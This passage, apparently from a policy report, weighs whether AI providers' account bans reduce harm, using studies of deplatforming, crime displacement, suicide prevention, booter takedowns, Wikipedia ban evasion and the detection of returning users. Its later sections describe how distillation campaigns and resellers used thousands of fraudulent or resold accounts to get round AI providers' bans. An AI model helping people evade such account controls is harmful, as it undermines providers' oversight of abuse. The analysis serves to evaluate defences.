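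The users who still had Twitter accounts were busy there, with 69% of them active on an average day, so the fivefold difference on Gettr doesn't mean that a Twitter ban multiplies someone's activity on a fringe site by five. The suspended users seem to have taken an existing habit to the best site still open to them, and were perhaps a little less active than before. Their posts weren't significantly more toxic than the other group's Gettr posts, and longer use of Gettr made almost no difference to toxicity. People with accounts on both sites were more toxic on Twitter, where they had opponents to insult. However, the study has no tweets from the suspended users before their bans, so it can't show whether they had changed.

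*Banned* (Mitts, 2021) compares people's Gab posts before and after Twitter suspended them, but it covers only people who were already on both sites. Mitts found 30,444 Gab users with a Twitter account under the same name. Twitter suspended 2,200 of them between September 2020 and February 2021, and 745 of those were posting on Gab at the time. In the 90 days after suspension, their Gab posts scored 17% higher on an index of hate speech than before.

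That figure overstates the effect, because hate speech was rising across Gab in those months. After subtracting the rise among users whom Twitter hadn't suspended, Mitts's estimates imply an effect of about 10% after 30 days and 6% after 90, and the 90-day figure is not statistically significant. When she compared the suspended users only with people who had posted equally hateful material beforehand, the effects were larger, at about 17% and 11%.

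There are two other reasons for caution. The index measures how hateful the average Gab post was, not the total amount of hate users posted, which might have fallen because the suspended users had lost their Twitter accounts. Many of the suspensions also came in early January 2021, just as posts on Gab were getting angrier. In the larger comparison, Mitts gave the other users random dates in place of a suspension date. Unless those dates fell mostly in the same weeks, some of the January rise in anger would look like an effect of being suspended. Her later book, *Safe Havens for Hate* (2025), describes how extremist groups exploit the differences between platforms' rules.

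### Parler and the difference-in-differences method

Studies that follow people to one other site miss everyone who went somewhere else. The best attempt to solve this problem concerns Parler, a social network popular with the American far right. Amazon stopped hosting it on 11 January 2021, and it stayed offline until 25 February. *Deplatforming did not decrease Parler users' activity on fringe social media* (Horta Ribeiro, Hosseinmardi and colleagues, 2023) used data from Nielsen, a market research company that pays people to let it record their internet use. The data covered visits to Gab, Rumble, Telegram, 4chan and several other lightly moderated services, including visits by people who read without posting.

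Visits to the other fringe sites surged while Parler was down. The Capitol riot had just made such sites far more interesting to many people, so the shutdown may not have caused the surge. The researchers therefore used difference-in-differences, which takes the change among people affected by an event and subtracts the change among similar people who weren't.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that Parler users visited other fringe sites on 20% of days in December and 35% of days during the shutdown, a rise of 15 percentage points. Over the same period, users of other fringe sites who had hardly used Parler went from 40% to 44%. They saw the same riot and news but lost little when Parler closed, so their 4-point rise is an estimate of how much Parler users' visits would have risen without the shutdown. The estimated effect of the shutdown is the remaining 11 points.

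The same idea can be written as an equation:

*Y* = baseline + γ*P* + λ*T* + δ*PT* + error

*Y* is whether a person visited a fringe site on a given day. *P* is 1 during the shutdown and 0 before it, and *T* is 1 for Parler users and 0 for everyone else. So γ is the change that both groups share, λ is the gap between them before the shutdown, and δ is the extra change among Parler users, which is the effect the researchers wanted to measure.

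The estimates depend on the assumption that both groups would have changed by the same amount without the shutdown. Nobody can check this directly, but the researchers found that the two groups had been moving in parallel beforehand. They also matched people by demographic group and previous activity, which left 344 Parler users and 652 others. The table gives the estimated change, in percentage points, in the chance that a Parler user would visit on a given day.

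| | Desktop | Mobile |
|---|---|---|
| Parler | −7.4 | −17.6 |
| Other fringe sites | +10.9 | +15.9 |
| All fringe sites together | no significant change | no significant change |

The first two rows don't add up to the third because one person can visit Parler and Gab on the same day.

The Computational Social Science Lab at the University of Pennsylvania, where some of the researchers work, wrote in a summary that the increase elsewhere "almost exactly offset" the loss on Parler. That is a bit too strong, because a modest overall fall could have gone unnoticed in a sample of 344 people. Still, there is no sign of the large drop one would hope for after a site is completely removed. If anything, the method may understate displacement. The comparison group was using the sites that Parler's users moved to. If the newcomers made those sites livelier, the comparison group would have visited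 more too, and the calculation would subtract too much.

The study is also limited because it covers six unusually tense weeks and counts visits without examining what people read or wrote. Parler users all lost their site at once, so they could follow one another to a new one, unlike someone who loses a single account.

Parler came back with stricter rules, which it needed to return to Apple's app store. *Causal Insights into Parler's Content Moderation Shift* (Kumarswamy, Singhal and Nilizadeh, 2025) compared posts from before and after, using Twitter as a baseline to account for outside events, and found that every kind of toxicity it measured had fallen. So pressure on a fringe service can change the service. But the study could collect new posts from only about 433,000 of the 4 million users it started with, and some of the others had presumably settled elsewhere.

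### Attention across the internet

The best evidence that bans work comes from some of the same researchers as the Parler study, which may be the best evidence that bans fail. *Deplatforming Norm-Violating Influencers on Social Media Reduces Overall Online Attention Toward Them* (Horta Ribeiro, Jhaver and colleagues, 2024) studied 165 bans of 101 influencers by Facebook, Instagram, Twitter and YouTube. It measured how often people searched for each influencer on Google and opened the influencer's Wikipedia page. Both measures count fans who have moved to other platforms, provided they still look the influencer up.

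A difference-in-differences study compared banned influencers with influencers whom platforms banned later. A year after a ban, Google searches for the influencer were 63% lower than they would otherwise have been, and Wikipedia views were 43% lower. The margins of error are wide (46% to 75% for Google), but even a 46% drop is large. The researchers argue that the true effect is probably larger, because a ban usually follows a scandal, which draws attention to the influencer.

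The effect was stronger for influencers who had been getting a lot of attention. Temporary and permanent bans had similar effects. The researchers consider this their most useful result for platforms, but it is suggestive at best, because the estimate is too imprecise to rule out a large difference between the two in either direction.

Searches are also an imperfect measure of influence. A devoted follower who has bookmarked the influencer's new site doesn't need to search for him, so the study could miss the people Blackburn worries about. But those who are banned do seem to lose their wider audience. Britain First, a British far-right group, had 1.8 million followers on Facebook before its ban in 2018. It had about 12,000 on Gab, according to research that Buntain and colleagues cite.

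Their own study describes what happened across several platforms after the bans of January 2021. Gab went from about 58,000 posts a day in the month before the riot to 129,000 in the month after, and was still at 74,000 in April. Its posts also became more hateful on average. On Twitter, posts containing hate speech terms rose by more than half in the week of the riot, then fell back, but not below December's level. The researchers don't claim that the bans caused these changes, and they can't tell whether Gab's existing users became more hateful or hateful people arrived from elsewhere. They used a classifier to measure hate on Gab. In a test, more than half of the posts it labelled as hateful were not, so small changes in their index are weak evidence.

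### Why the results conflict

Most of these studies are compatible because they measured different things in different people. Reach fell in every study that measured it. Activity fell in communities that built their own websites, rose among people who moved to Gab, and stayed about the same for Parler users across all fringe sites. Toxicity fell slightly among people who stayed on Reddit. It rose on Voat and Gab but apparently not on Gettr.

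A study's findings can depend heavily on whether it follows the people who stayed on a platform or the people who left. Suppose a platform closes a forum whose 1,000 members each write 10 hateful posts a week. Six hundred members stay on the platform and write 4 each, 300 stop posting, and 100 move to a fringe site and write 20 each. A study of those who stayed would find a 60% fall in hateful posts, while a study of those who moved would find twice as many as before. Both would be right, and the weekly total would have fallen from 10,000 posts to 4,400.

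These numbers are invented, and the total could have risen if more users had migrated. None of the studies counted all three groups, so we can't tell from them whether the total rose or fell after a real ban. The Parler study came closest, but it counted visits instead of posts.

People who moved to Gab became more toxic, but those who moved to Gettr seem not to have. The difference may be due to who was in the samples. The Gettr users all had verified accounts, often in the names of public figures with reputations to protect, while Gab's users included many neo-Nazis.

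Horta Ribeiro and colleagues conjecture that the gap between the Parler users and the influencers comes from a difference in how people find content. Some people come across an influencer while doing something else, which the researchers call coincidental attention, and others go looking, which they call deliberate attention. When Twitter bans an influencer such as Alex Jones, everyone who used to see him by accident stops seeing him. Parler's users had chosen to be there, and when it closed they chose somewhere similar. This explanation fits the researchers' results well.

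### What carries over to AI

The most consistent benefit of social media bans is that they shrink the banned user's audience, but a lone chatbot user has no audience. A chatbot user's attention is also entirely deliberate, so the Parler users are a better guide than the influencers to what banned chatbot users would do. The Parler users seem to have replaced what they lost within weeks.

Influence campaigns are the main exception because they need an audience. But that audience is on social media, where an AI provider can't close the campaign's accounts. The provider's ban reduces the campaign's reach only if the campaign then posts less or its posts become less convincing, or if the provider tells the social media platforms what it found and they act on it. Much the same is true of frauds that depend on contacting thousands of possible victims.

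Social media bans also affect users who aren't banned. After the January 2021 bans, other Twitter users shared less misinformation, partly because the people they used to copy it from were gone. Buntain and colleagues mention a study of chatrooms on the streaming site Twitch in which people became less hostile after seeing others get banned. Neither effect has an obvious counterpart on AI services, because chatbot users don't see each other's conversations or bans. Banning an extremist group from a large platform also stops it from recruiting there. This benefit has no obvious counterpart either, because someone planning an attack with a chatbot usually isn't recruiting anybody.

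Moving is probably easier for chatbot users too. Someone who leaves Twitter loses their followers and the people they talk to, which is presumably why Gettr users who still had Twitter accounts spent most of their time on Twitter. A fringe social network also needs many users before it is worth joining, and Voat had few in 2015. A chatbot is useful even if nobody else uses it. Banned users lose their saved conversations and may end up with a worse chatbot, but they don't have to persuade anyone to come with them. So the share of people who gave up after social media bans probably overstates how many would give up after an AI ban.

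People who move to Gab find a community that shares their grievance and rewards them for expressing it. Mitts suggests this might explain the rise in hate speech she found, though she didn't test it. A banned AI user who switches to another model finds no such community. The rise in toxicity on Gab and Voat and its absence on Gettr are therefore both weak evidence about whether banned AI users would become more dangerous.

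A final difference is that the average user's behavior is a better measure of harm for online hate than for shootings or stalking. Online hate comes from many posts by many people, and Reddit can tolerate 5% of users becoming much more toxic if hardly anyone reads their posts. With shootings or stalking, a handful of people do nearly all the harm, so a provider learns very little about them from a small improvement in the average user. If a provider banned a thousand people and 990 lost interest, the ban would look like a success in a study of average toxicity, even if total harm rose because the ban made the other ten much more likely to kill someone.

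## Evidence from crime prevention, suicide prevention and cybercrime takedowns

Unlike a social media ban, which mainly takes away an audience, a chatbot ban takes away a tool. Criminologists and suicide researchers have spent decades studying what people do when a tool or an opportunity disappears. More recently, computer scientists have studied what happens when police or companies shut down illegal or abusive websites. Most people stopped in some of these cases but were back within days in others.

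### When offenders switch

*Understanding crime displacement* (Cornish and Clarke, 1987) argues that an offender who is blocked from his usual crime will switch only to one that offers similar rewards for similar effort, skill and risk. Each kind of crime has its own opportunities, costs and benefits, which the paper calls "choice-structuring properties". A thief might consider how much a crime pays, how long it takes, what skill it needs and how risky it is. A shoplifter who finds a shop full of guards may try another shop, but he is unlikely to take up armed robbery. People who doubt that locks and cameras reduce crime often picture a less selective offender, such as a burglar who finds one house locked and tries the next.

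Offenders' accounts fit this fairly well. When Bennett and Wright interviewed burglars for a 1984 book, only 43% said they would look for another target if something stopped them. Some took the setback as bad luck and gave up for the day. After a police crackdown in a London park, women who had sold sex there said they had stopped because the nearest alternative was too far away. In *Displacement*, a review of the early research, Hesseling adds that offenders switch most readily to targets they already know.

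For a banned AI user, another chatbot has nearly all the properties of the old one. It needs the same skills, costs little or nothing and takes a minute to open. The theory therefore predicts a lot of switching between AI services but much less from AI to older methods, at least among people who used AI to make up for skills they lack. Someone who needed a chatbot to write malware can't easily write it without one.

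### Does crime just move elsewhere?

*Assessing the Extent of Crime Displacement and Diffusion of Benefits* (Guerette and Bowers, 2009) reviewed 102 evaluations of measures that make crime harder or riskier, such as locks, lighting and cameras. The evaluations contained 574 observations of crime outside the measures' direct reach. Displacement, in which crime moves elsewhere, appeared in 26% of these observations, and diffusion of benefits, in which crime also falls outside that reach, appeared in 27%. When crime did move, the increase elsewhere was usually smaller than the reduction the measure produced.

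The Center for Problem-Oriented Policing recommends using these percentages only as a general guide. It explains that two reviewers recorded whether each result was "consistent with" displacement or diffusion. Burglary can rise in the next street for many reasons besides displacement. But if crime simply moved whenever police blocked it, displacement would be far more common than these percentages indicate.

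*The unintended consequences of crime prevention measures*, a later review by the British security research centre CREST, covers studies published up to March 2021. Of 69 studies that looked for displacement, 38 (55%) found some, and of 33 that looked for diffusion of benefits, 30 (91%) found it. The displacement figure is twice Guerette and Bowers' partly because CREST counted studies with any sign of displacement, while Guerette and Bowers counted individual observations, and one study can contain several. CREST concludes that diffusion is more likely than displacement, but these numbers are weak evidence for that because researchers probably look for diffusion mainly where they expect to find it.

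A bigger problem in applying this research to AI is that most of it measures whether crime moved a few streets away. Distance discourages burglars, who have to travel and learn a new area, but it doesn't discourage chatbot users. Offenders who change their timing, target or method are a closer comparison, but researchers have studied them much less. Only 5% of Guerette and Bowers' observations covered displacement in time, but it appeared in 36% of those. Displacement to other targets was covered in 14% of observations and appeared in 33% of those, while displacement to other places appeared in 23% of the observations that covered it. Displacement may therefore be more common in the forms that matter most for AI, although the samples are small.

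Crime can also fall a lot overall even when some offenders switch methods. Bowers, Johnson and Hirschfield (2004) studied a scheme that put gates across the alleys behind houses. After a while burglars began to break in through the front more often, but burglary in the area still fell substantially. Organised criminals with a lot of money at stake seem to adapt more successfully. CREST describes how port employees in Rotterdam began helping cocaine traffickers get past the checks after the port tightened its security.

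### Removing a means of suicide

In the early 1960s British homes used coal gas, which contained carbon monoxide, and more than 40% of suicides in England and Wales involved it. Over the following years the gas industry, mainly to save money, adopted cleaner production methods and then natural gas, which contains no carbon monoxide. Clarke and Mayhew (1988), in *The British Gas Suicide Story and Its Criminological Implications*, report that annual suicides fell 35%, from 5,714 in 1963 to 3,693 in 1975, while suicide was rising in most other European countries.

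The dispute is about how many people switched to another method. Gas suicides fell by about 2,300 a year and total suicides by about 2,000, so suicides by other methods must have risen by roughly 300. Even if all 300 people would otherwise have used gas, about one person switched for every eight gas deaths avoided. *Method availability and the prevention of suicide* (Gunnell, Middleton and Frankel, 2000) found that the benefit was greatest among older people. Among younger people, an increase in overdoses cancelled out part of it.

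The change in the gas supply explains the fall much better than improved medical care or the growth of the Samaritans, a telephone helpline, which sceptics have also suggested as causes. Those changes should have reduced suicides by other methods too, but these rose.

Barriers at bridges and other suicide sites give a more direct test of displacement. *The effectiveness of structural interventions at suicide hotspots* (Pirkis, Spittal and colleagues, 2013) combined nine studies. Suicides at the protected sites fell by 86%. Suicides by the same method rose by 44% at nearby sites but fell by 28% across the cities as a whole. The review didn't count people who switched to a different method.

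Barriers work partly because many suicidal crises are brief, so even a short delay can save a life. Seiden (1978), in *Where Are They Now?*, traced 515 people who had been stopped from jumping off the Golden Gate Bridge and found that about 94% were still alive or had died of natural causes, often decades later.

Attackers often take longer to act than people in a suicidal crisis. Silver, Simons and Craun (2018), an FBI study of American mass shooters and similar attackers, found that 77% of those with a known planning time had planned for at least a week. Van Rootselaar attacked eight months after her ban, and Doe's ex-boyfriend harassed her for months. A short delay does less to stop people like these, though it may still help when an attacker is in an acute crisis, and some attackers are suicidal.

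The gas case also differs from a ban because the dangerous gas disappeared from every home and nobody could order it from another supplier. An account ban removes one user's access and leaves everyone else's in place. The closer equivalent in AI would be to change a model so that it withholds dangerous help from everyone, but other developers' models would still be unchanged.

### Takedowns of DDoS-for-hire services

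A distributed denial-of-service (DDoS) attack floods a website or a home internet connection with so much traffic that it stops working. Services called booters sell these attacks for as little as a few dollars a month, mostly to people with little technical skill. Like chatbots, booters give unskilled people abilities they would otherwise lack.

Police have shut down booters several times. In *Booting the Booters*, Collier, Thomas and colleagues measured the results up to early 2019. They counted attacks around the world using decoy servers that attackers mistook for useful equipment, then compared each week's total with the number expected from the season and the long-term trend. In *Assessing the Aftermath*, Vu, Kristoff and colleagues (2025) did the same for the next two waves of shutdowns, using four datasets.

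| Intervention | Fall in attacks | Duration |
|---|---|---|
| Hacking forum closes its booter section, October 2016 | 30% | 13 weeks |
| Police seize Webstresser, a large booter, April 2018 | 21% | 3 weeks |
| FBI seizes 15 web addresses, December 2018 | 32% | 10 weeks |
| FBI seizes 49 web addresses, December 2022 | 20–40% | about 6 weeks at most |
| FBI seizes 13 web addresses, May 2023 | no clear fall | none |

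Attacks often dip around Christmas anyway, so some of the fall in December 2022 may have had nothing to do with the police.

The longest-lasting effect came from closing the section of HackForums, an online forum, where booter services advertised. The closure left the services running but made them harder for customers to find. A replacement forum attracted fewer than 800 members.

Most of the seized services quickly reappeared. *DDoS Hide & Seek* (Kopp, Wichtlhuber and colleagues, 2019) found one of them among the world's million most popular sites within three days of the 2018 operation. Its owners had registered the new address six months earlier, and customers' old passwords still worked. In December 2022 the FBI seized 48 booters, about half of those then operating. Twenty-five came back, typically within a day, but the other 23 never did. All 11 of the booters seized in May 2023 came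 back. Nine of them had also been seized in December, so the police were now facing the more committed operators, who had also become faster at setting up new sites.

The services that returned had lost 80–90% of their visitors, but worldwide attacks recovered within about six weeks. Vu and colleagues suggest that customers moved to new services or other methods of attack.

Small obstacles can drive away many of a service's customers. When PayPal closed accounts linked to booters, only 11% of the PayPal customers of vDOS, a large booter, switched to paying in Bitcoin, according to research that Collier and colleagues cite. Some of the others probably went to a competitor. vDOS seems to have stayed profitable until police arrested its owners.

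### Kiwi Farms and the dark-web markets

Kiwi Farms is a forum whose members organise harassment campaigns, and some of their targets have killed themselves. In August 2022 a member falsely reported a Canadian trans activist for murder, which brought armed police to her home. She started a campaign to get technology companies to drop the forum. On 3 September Cloudflare stopped protecting the site from DDoS attacks. Other companies then dropped it too, including some that run the internet's main long-distance networks. The forum went offline for a week in September and another in October, but its owner found new suppliers each time.

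*No Easy Way Out* (Vu, Hutchings and Anderson, 2023) found that posts, active users and traffic had all fallen by about half and were still down at the end of the year. About 87% of casual users left. Core members, about 9% of users, had written 80% of the posts before the disruption. Half of them stayed, and they wrote nearly as often as before once the site was back. While it was down, many users chatted on Telegram, but they returned when they could, and there was no sign of a mass move to the main rival forum. The publicity also attracted about 1,500 newcomers, whose posts were unusually toxic for the first few weeks.

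The forum shrank by half, but the harm may not have fallen by the same amount. The researchers had no data on harassment outside the forum, and half of the core members would probably be enough to organise a campaign against someone. But a campaign also needs other people to join in, and most of the casual users had left.

Dark-web markets recovered fastest. These sites sell drugs, stolen bank cards and other illegal goods, usually for Bitcoin. *Collective Dynamics of Dark Web Marketplaces* (ElBahrawy, Alessandretti and colleagues, 2019) used Bitcoin records to study 24 closures. Police closed some of the markets and owners closed others, several of them running off with their customers' money. Total trading across the markets dipped after each closure but recovered in nine days on average, and within three days in half the cases. Most regular traders were active elsewhere within five days.

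The people who moved were the heavy users, with a median trading volume of about $3,900, compared with $390 for those who didn't move. About two-thirds of those who moved chose the same new market, usually the largest one left. *Identifying key players in dark web marketplaces* (2023) finds that people who already trade on several markets at once connect those markets to one another. It also finds that the system's resilience depends more on its buyers than its sellers, which is a problem for police who concentrate on arresting sellers.

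### What predicts displacement

Displacement seems most likely when people want something badly, know of an easy substitute and belong to a group that can help them move. Dark-web traders met all three conditions, and their market recovered in days. People in Britain who lost access to coal gas had no equivalent substitute, and most of those who might have used it for suicide did not turn to another method. Kiwi Farms falls in between, because its determined owner told members where to find the site, but most didn't care enough to follow.

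None of these cases is quite like an AI ban. A takedown closes a service to everyone, while a ban leaves it open to anyone the provider doesn't recognise, including the banned person with a new account, so a ban is easier to get around. After a takedown, an administrator can tell users the service's new address. A banned person has no such help but hardly needs it, because other chatbots are easy to find.

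Professional fraud and hacking crews can return using spare accounts, much as the booter operators used spare web addresses, so a ban may interrupt them for only a few days. Amateurs who rely on AI for skills they lack are more like the booters' customers, and some will drop out after a ban. Repeated bans could then become less effective as the amateurs leave and the professionals get better at coming back.

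State influence teams meet all three conditions more fully than anyone else, and the takedown evidence suggests that a ban alone would delay them by weeks at most.

Some people who seek sexual images of children have a long-standing interest and belong to communities that share directions to new sources, and they will probably move elsewhere. Others may be casual users who would lose interest, as most casual users of Kiwi Farms did. Criminologists call displacement malign when the new crime is worse than the old one, as with a move from generated images to photographs of real children. Even a low rate of such displacement could offset much of the benefit of a ban.

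A stalker's motive is strong and tied to one person, so he won't switch targets as a burglar might. He acts alone, but as Doe's case suggests, he can easily replace much of what AI gives him. A ban is therefore more likely to change the form of the harassment than to end it.

Would-be attackers are the hardest to predict. Some are in a crisis that could pass, and the suicide research gives some reason to hope that even a short interruption would help them, although switching to another chatbot is easier than getting to another bridge. Others plan for months and have plenty of time to find a substitute, so a delay helps only if somebody uses the time to intervene.

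## Whether banned users come back with new accounts

About half of the booters (websites that sell denial-of-service attacks) that the FBI seized in December 2022 were soon running again at new web addresses. A banned AI user can similarly return by opening an account with a new email address. The ban may still be useful, depending on how much money and effort the new account takes and how long it lasts.

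### Why free identities weaken punishment

*The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms* (Friedman and Resnick, 2001), a theoretical paper, showed that when people can freely create new identities, punishing an old one does little unless newcomers face some burden.

Their model describes a large online community in which strangers meet in random pairs and either cooperate or cheat. If both cooperate, each gains 1 point. If one cheats, the cheater gains 2 points and the other person loses 1. If both cheat, neither gains anything. Anyone can look up what a username has done before, but not who is behind it. In every round, some members leave for good and newcomers replace them.

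If nobody can change names, people can deter each other from cheating by cooperating with anyone who has a clean record and cheating anyone who cheated in the previous round. A cheater then gains one extra point immediately but loses more than that later.

This arrangement fails when new names are free. A player can cheat, take the extra point and return under a new name with a clean record. If members cooperate with newcomers, he can do this in every round. The members could threaten to stop cooperating altogether after a single offence by anyone, but then one troublemaker, or one person pressing the wrong key, would end cooperation for everyone.

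The members can also treat newcomers badly. If established members usually cheat newcomers, a newcomer tends to lose a point in the first round instead of gaining one. A member who drops a name and starts again under a new one then loses up to 2 points, which is more than the 1 point gained by cheating. Friedman and Resnick call this "paying your dues", and most of the people who lose points this way are honest newcomers. They proved that in a large community where people sometimes make mistakes, no other stable arrangement does much better. If a tenth of the members leave each round, the community loses about 5% of what full cooperation would have produced.

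An AI provider can punish people directly, without relying on other users to do it, but it faces a similar problem. If new accounts are free, instant and fully functional, a banned user loses little more than the contents of the old account, though these can matter a lot to ordinary customers. After many people complained of losing their ChatGPT accounts in November 2026, the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心 wrote that the real trouble was the loss of saved prompts, half-finished projects and work for clients. Someone who uses a chatbot to plan an attack probably keeps less in the account that they would miss. The provider can make new accounts harder to get by requiring newcomers to wait, pay or prove who they are, but honest newcomers would have to meet the same requirements.

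The theory also assumes that people weigh losses against gains. An obsessed stalker may accept almost any dues, and a state employee's superiors will pay them. For people like these, how quickly the provider finds each new account matters more than the dues.

### How much access a persistent user keeps

Suppose a banned user always comes back. Let *L* be the average number of days before the provider detects and closes an account, and *D* the average number of days the user then needs to return. Each cycle lasts *L* + *D* days, and the user has access for *L* of them:

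share of time with access = *L* / (*L* + *D*)

The table shows the result for some invented numbers.

| | User returns after 1 day | User returns after 7 days |
|---|---|---|
| **Provider detects the account after 60 days** | 98% | 90% |
| **Provider detects the account after 3 days** | 75% | 30% |

If a provider takes two months to find each account, this user keeps nearly all his access. Delaying his return by a week makes little difference when detection is that slow. Faster detection helps more, and combining it with the delay cuts his access to 30%.

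Most people presumably don't keep coming back forever. If a user has a chance *r* of returning after each ban, he will open *r* / (1 − *r*) more accounts on average, which is four if *r* is 80% and one if *r* is 50%. Four more accounts give him 240 days of access if each lasts 60 days, but 12 if each lasts 3 days. So detecting new accounts quickly helps even against someone who is very likely to return, and it may also discourage him from returning.

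The harm returning users can do depends on what they need the chatbot for, as well as how long they have access. A fraud crew that needs it every day loses most of its output if it has access only 30% of the time. But someone who wants one dangerous question answered needs only an evening, so three days of access is more than enough.

The formula also assumes that the user has one account at a time. If he has a spare when the provider closes the first, *D* is zero and he never loses access, no matter how briefly each account lasts. To interrupt his access, the provider has to find all his accounts at once.

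### People who came back to Wikipedia and Twitter

The best measurements come from Wikipedia, where moderators investigate people who run several accounts and publish the results. Niverthi, Verma and Kumar (2022), in *Characterizing, Detecting, and Predicting Online Ban Evasion*, used these records to find 8,551 people who were banned, opened a new account and were banned again. Half returned within about five days. Their original accounts lasted a median of 18 days, and their new ones a median of three and a half days.

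Putting those medians into the formula gives a very rough estimate that a returning user has access about 42% of the time. The formula requires averages, and the average gap must be much longer than five days because some people waited years before returning. That would make the true figure lower. But the study includes only people whom moderators caught, and the new accounts of those who weren't caught may have lasted much longer. Even among those caught, 32% of the new accounts outlasted the old ones.

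I expect AI services to detect returning users more slowly than Wikipedia does. Wikipedia edits are public, so any volunteer who remembers a banned user can recognise their habits, whereas only the provider can see a private conversation with a chatbot.

The people who returned to Wikipedia had also been less conspicuous from the start. Banned users not known to have returned had typically lasted four hours and made three edits, compared with 18 days and 15 edits for those who came back. Those who came back had also sworn less. They may have returned because they had more invested in the site. But if AI services show the same pattern, the users who come back will be harder to spot than the average banned user, and a provider that tests its detection on average banned users will overestimate how well it catches those who return.

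The study can't show what share of banned users return, because it started with people who had. Its comparison group is 55,027 banned users who weren't known to have come back, filtered down from about 1.35 million banned accounts. Because of that filtering, the 13% return rate one could calculate from the two groups would be meaningless. Niverthi and colleagues also cite a statistic from Reddit that its moderators identify only 10% of ban evaders, but this doesn't show how many banned people evade their bans either.

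Some Islamic State supporters and some counterterrorism professionals argued that Twitter's suspensions of supporters were futile because users simply made new accounts. *The Islamic State's Diminishing Returns on Twitter* (Berger and Perez, 2016) followed a list of English-speaking supporters between June and October 2015 and examined the four who had returned most often. All four lost followers and became less active over the period. Two of them then stayed online for several days in a row but didn't get near their earlier levels.

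The sample is only four people, and all four returned under the same display names, which made them easy to find. Berger and Perez suggest that activity may have dropped because the users were discouraged or because they were more careful to avoid another suspension, and argue that the result is the same either way. That is fair for propaganda, because a cautious propagandist reaches fewer people. But a chatbot user who becomes more cautious may be just as dangerous and harder to detect.

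In the month with daily data, Twitter suspended an average of about 1.8% of the listed accounts per day, which implies that a typical account survived for roughly eight weeks. By the formula, a user who came back the next day would have had access 98% of the time. The suspensions still hurt these users because they had to rebuild their following after each one. A chatbot user has no following to rebuild, so detection as slow as Twitter's in 2015 probably wouldn't be enough for an AI service.

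Twitter had more success when it concentrated on one person. The supporter who maintained the list kept returning after suspensions and, from late August, immediately restored the whole list of more than 1,000 accounts each time, probably with an app. After taking a break in September, the user returned and faced much heavier suspensions. The user soon gave up on the list and had not re-established a lasting presence by the following February.

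### Accounts for sale

People who don't want to open accounts themselves can buy them. The Cambridge Online Trust and Safety Index, which researchers at the University of Cambridge launched in December 2025, tracks the price of getting a fake account past phone verification on hundreds of online platforms. In the year to July 2025, the average was about 26 cents with an American number and 10 cents with a British one, but nearly $5 with a Japanese one. These prices are what Friedman and Resnick call dues, and in most places they are tiny. Even the Japanese price is negligible for a crew earning thousands of dollars from a fraud.

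There is a similar trade in access to AI models. *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns...* (2026), a joint warning from the American security agencies NSA, CISA and FBI, describes a grey market of resellers known as "transfer stations", which pass customers' requests on to American models and make the customers hard to trace. The warning is about distillation, or training one model on the outputs of another. AI companies often distil their own models but forbid competitors to distil them without permission.

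The largest known networks of fraudulent AI accounts were used for distillation. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accuses three Chinese AI companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with its model Claude. One reseller ran over 20,000 accounts at once. When Anthropic banned an account, another replaced it, so *D* in the formula was zero.

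That reseller mixed the distillation requests with requests from unrelated customers. So a banned individual could in principle be one of thousands of people using a reseller's accounts, and the provider would have no individual account to ban. If the provider shut down the network, he would lose access with everyone else, but the provider still wouldn't know he had been using it.

OpenAI faced a campaign that grew even faster. OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* (September 2026) dates the earliest activity to the first week of July. According to CyberScoop's *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack* (2026), OpenAI counted 4,000 users making suspicious requests on 24 and 25 July, and 15,000 by 28 July, when it stopped the operation. OpenAI attributed a core group to people working for Moonshot, but it published no technical evidence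 and wasn't sure that all the activity was connected. It banned the accounts, tightened sign-up controls and fixed the flaw that the campaign exploited. The fix was probably the more durable measure, because it applied to every account the operators might open later.

OpenAI has since tried to remove whole networks of accounts at once, an approach it described in November in *Combatting adversarial distillation*. According to a summary by the Chinese outlet 新智元, OpenAI has been banning thousands of coordinated accounts a week, and tens of thousands in some weeks, with a marked increase over the summer. OpenAI aims to make distillation slower and more expensive and to leave the operators with less data, but it doesn't promise to keep them out.

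These cases involve organisations with money and staff. They are a fair guide to what state influence teams and large fraud crews can do, and in October 2025 OpenAI reported "recidivism" by an influence operation that probably came from Russia. But they provide very little evidence about how often a lone stalker or would-be attacker returns.

No AI provider seems to have published the share of banned users who return with new accounts. The Tumbler Ridge shooter's second account went unnoticed, and in the letter about the case O'Leary promised to get better at detecting repeat offenders, prioritising the most dangerous, but gave no return rate. Any published rate would be a minimum, since a provider can count only the returns it notices. A low rate could mean that few people come back or that the provider is bad at recognising them.

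### Matching new accounts to old ones

A provider can enforce a ban by comparing each new account with those it has closed, using signals such as payment details, the device, the internet connection and what the user asks for. Niverthi and colleagues show that behaviour alone can help identify returning users. Given a returning user and a harmless newcomer, their program would rate the returning user as the more likely ban evader about 85% of the time, based on each account's first three edits. Once moderators knew that an account belonged to a returning user, the program nearly always ranked the right banned account at or near the top of its list of candidates.

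Banned users who return are hard to identify without also flagging many innocent people, because they are rare among new users. Suppose a million people open accounts and 1,000 of them are banned users. A program that catches 85% of the banned users and wrongly flags 1% of everyone else would flag 850 banned users and 9,990 innocent people, so only about 8% of its flags would be right. These numbers are invented, but any service with hundreds of millions of users will have this problem unless its false alarms are extremely rare.

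Some evidence that two accounts belong to the same person is also weaker than it looks. Niverthi and colleagues point out that two people in the same place can have the same internet address. A university or a block of flats can share one, and families share computers and bank cards. If a provider closes every account linked to a suspicious one, as OpenAI does with distillation networks, it can easily ban an innocent relative.

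It is hard to say how often banned users return with new accounts. Many of the accounts banned in a wave in November 2026 had reportedly been shared or resold, but some users complained that they had only used their own accounts for ordinary purposes. OpenAI hadn't commented at the time, and 机器之心 described the explanations going around as speculation. It also noted that OpenAI had earlier banned a security researcher for "Cyber Abuse", then apologized and restored the account 11 days later.

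### Payment and identity checks

A provider can also make accounts harder to get. According to 机器之心, OpenAI began limiting how many paid accounts can share a device or payment card in early November 2026. This inconveniences someone running dozens of paid accounts but doesn't stop a banned user from opening a single free one.

Charging everybody would reach that person, but Friedman and Resnick explain why fees tend to keep out the wrong people. In one of their examples, money matters a hundred times as much to a community's poor members as to its rich ones. To stop a rich member from cheating for 1 extra point, the fee for a new name has to hurt him by about 1 point. The same fee hurts a poor member by 100 points, but belonging to the community gains him only about 10 points in total, so the poor stay away. Similarly, a $20 subscription might stop a teenager or a student in a poor country,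 but not a fraud crew.

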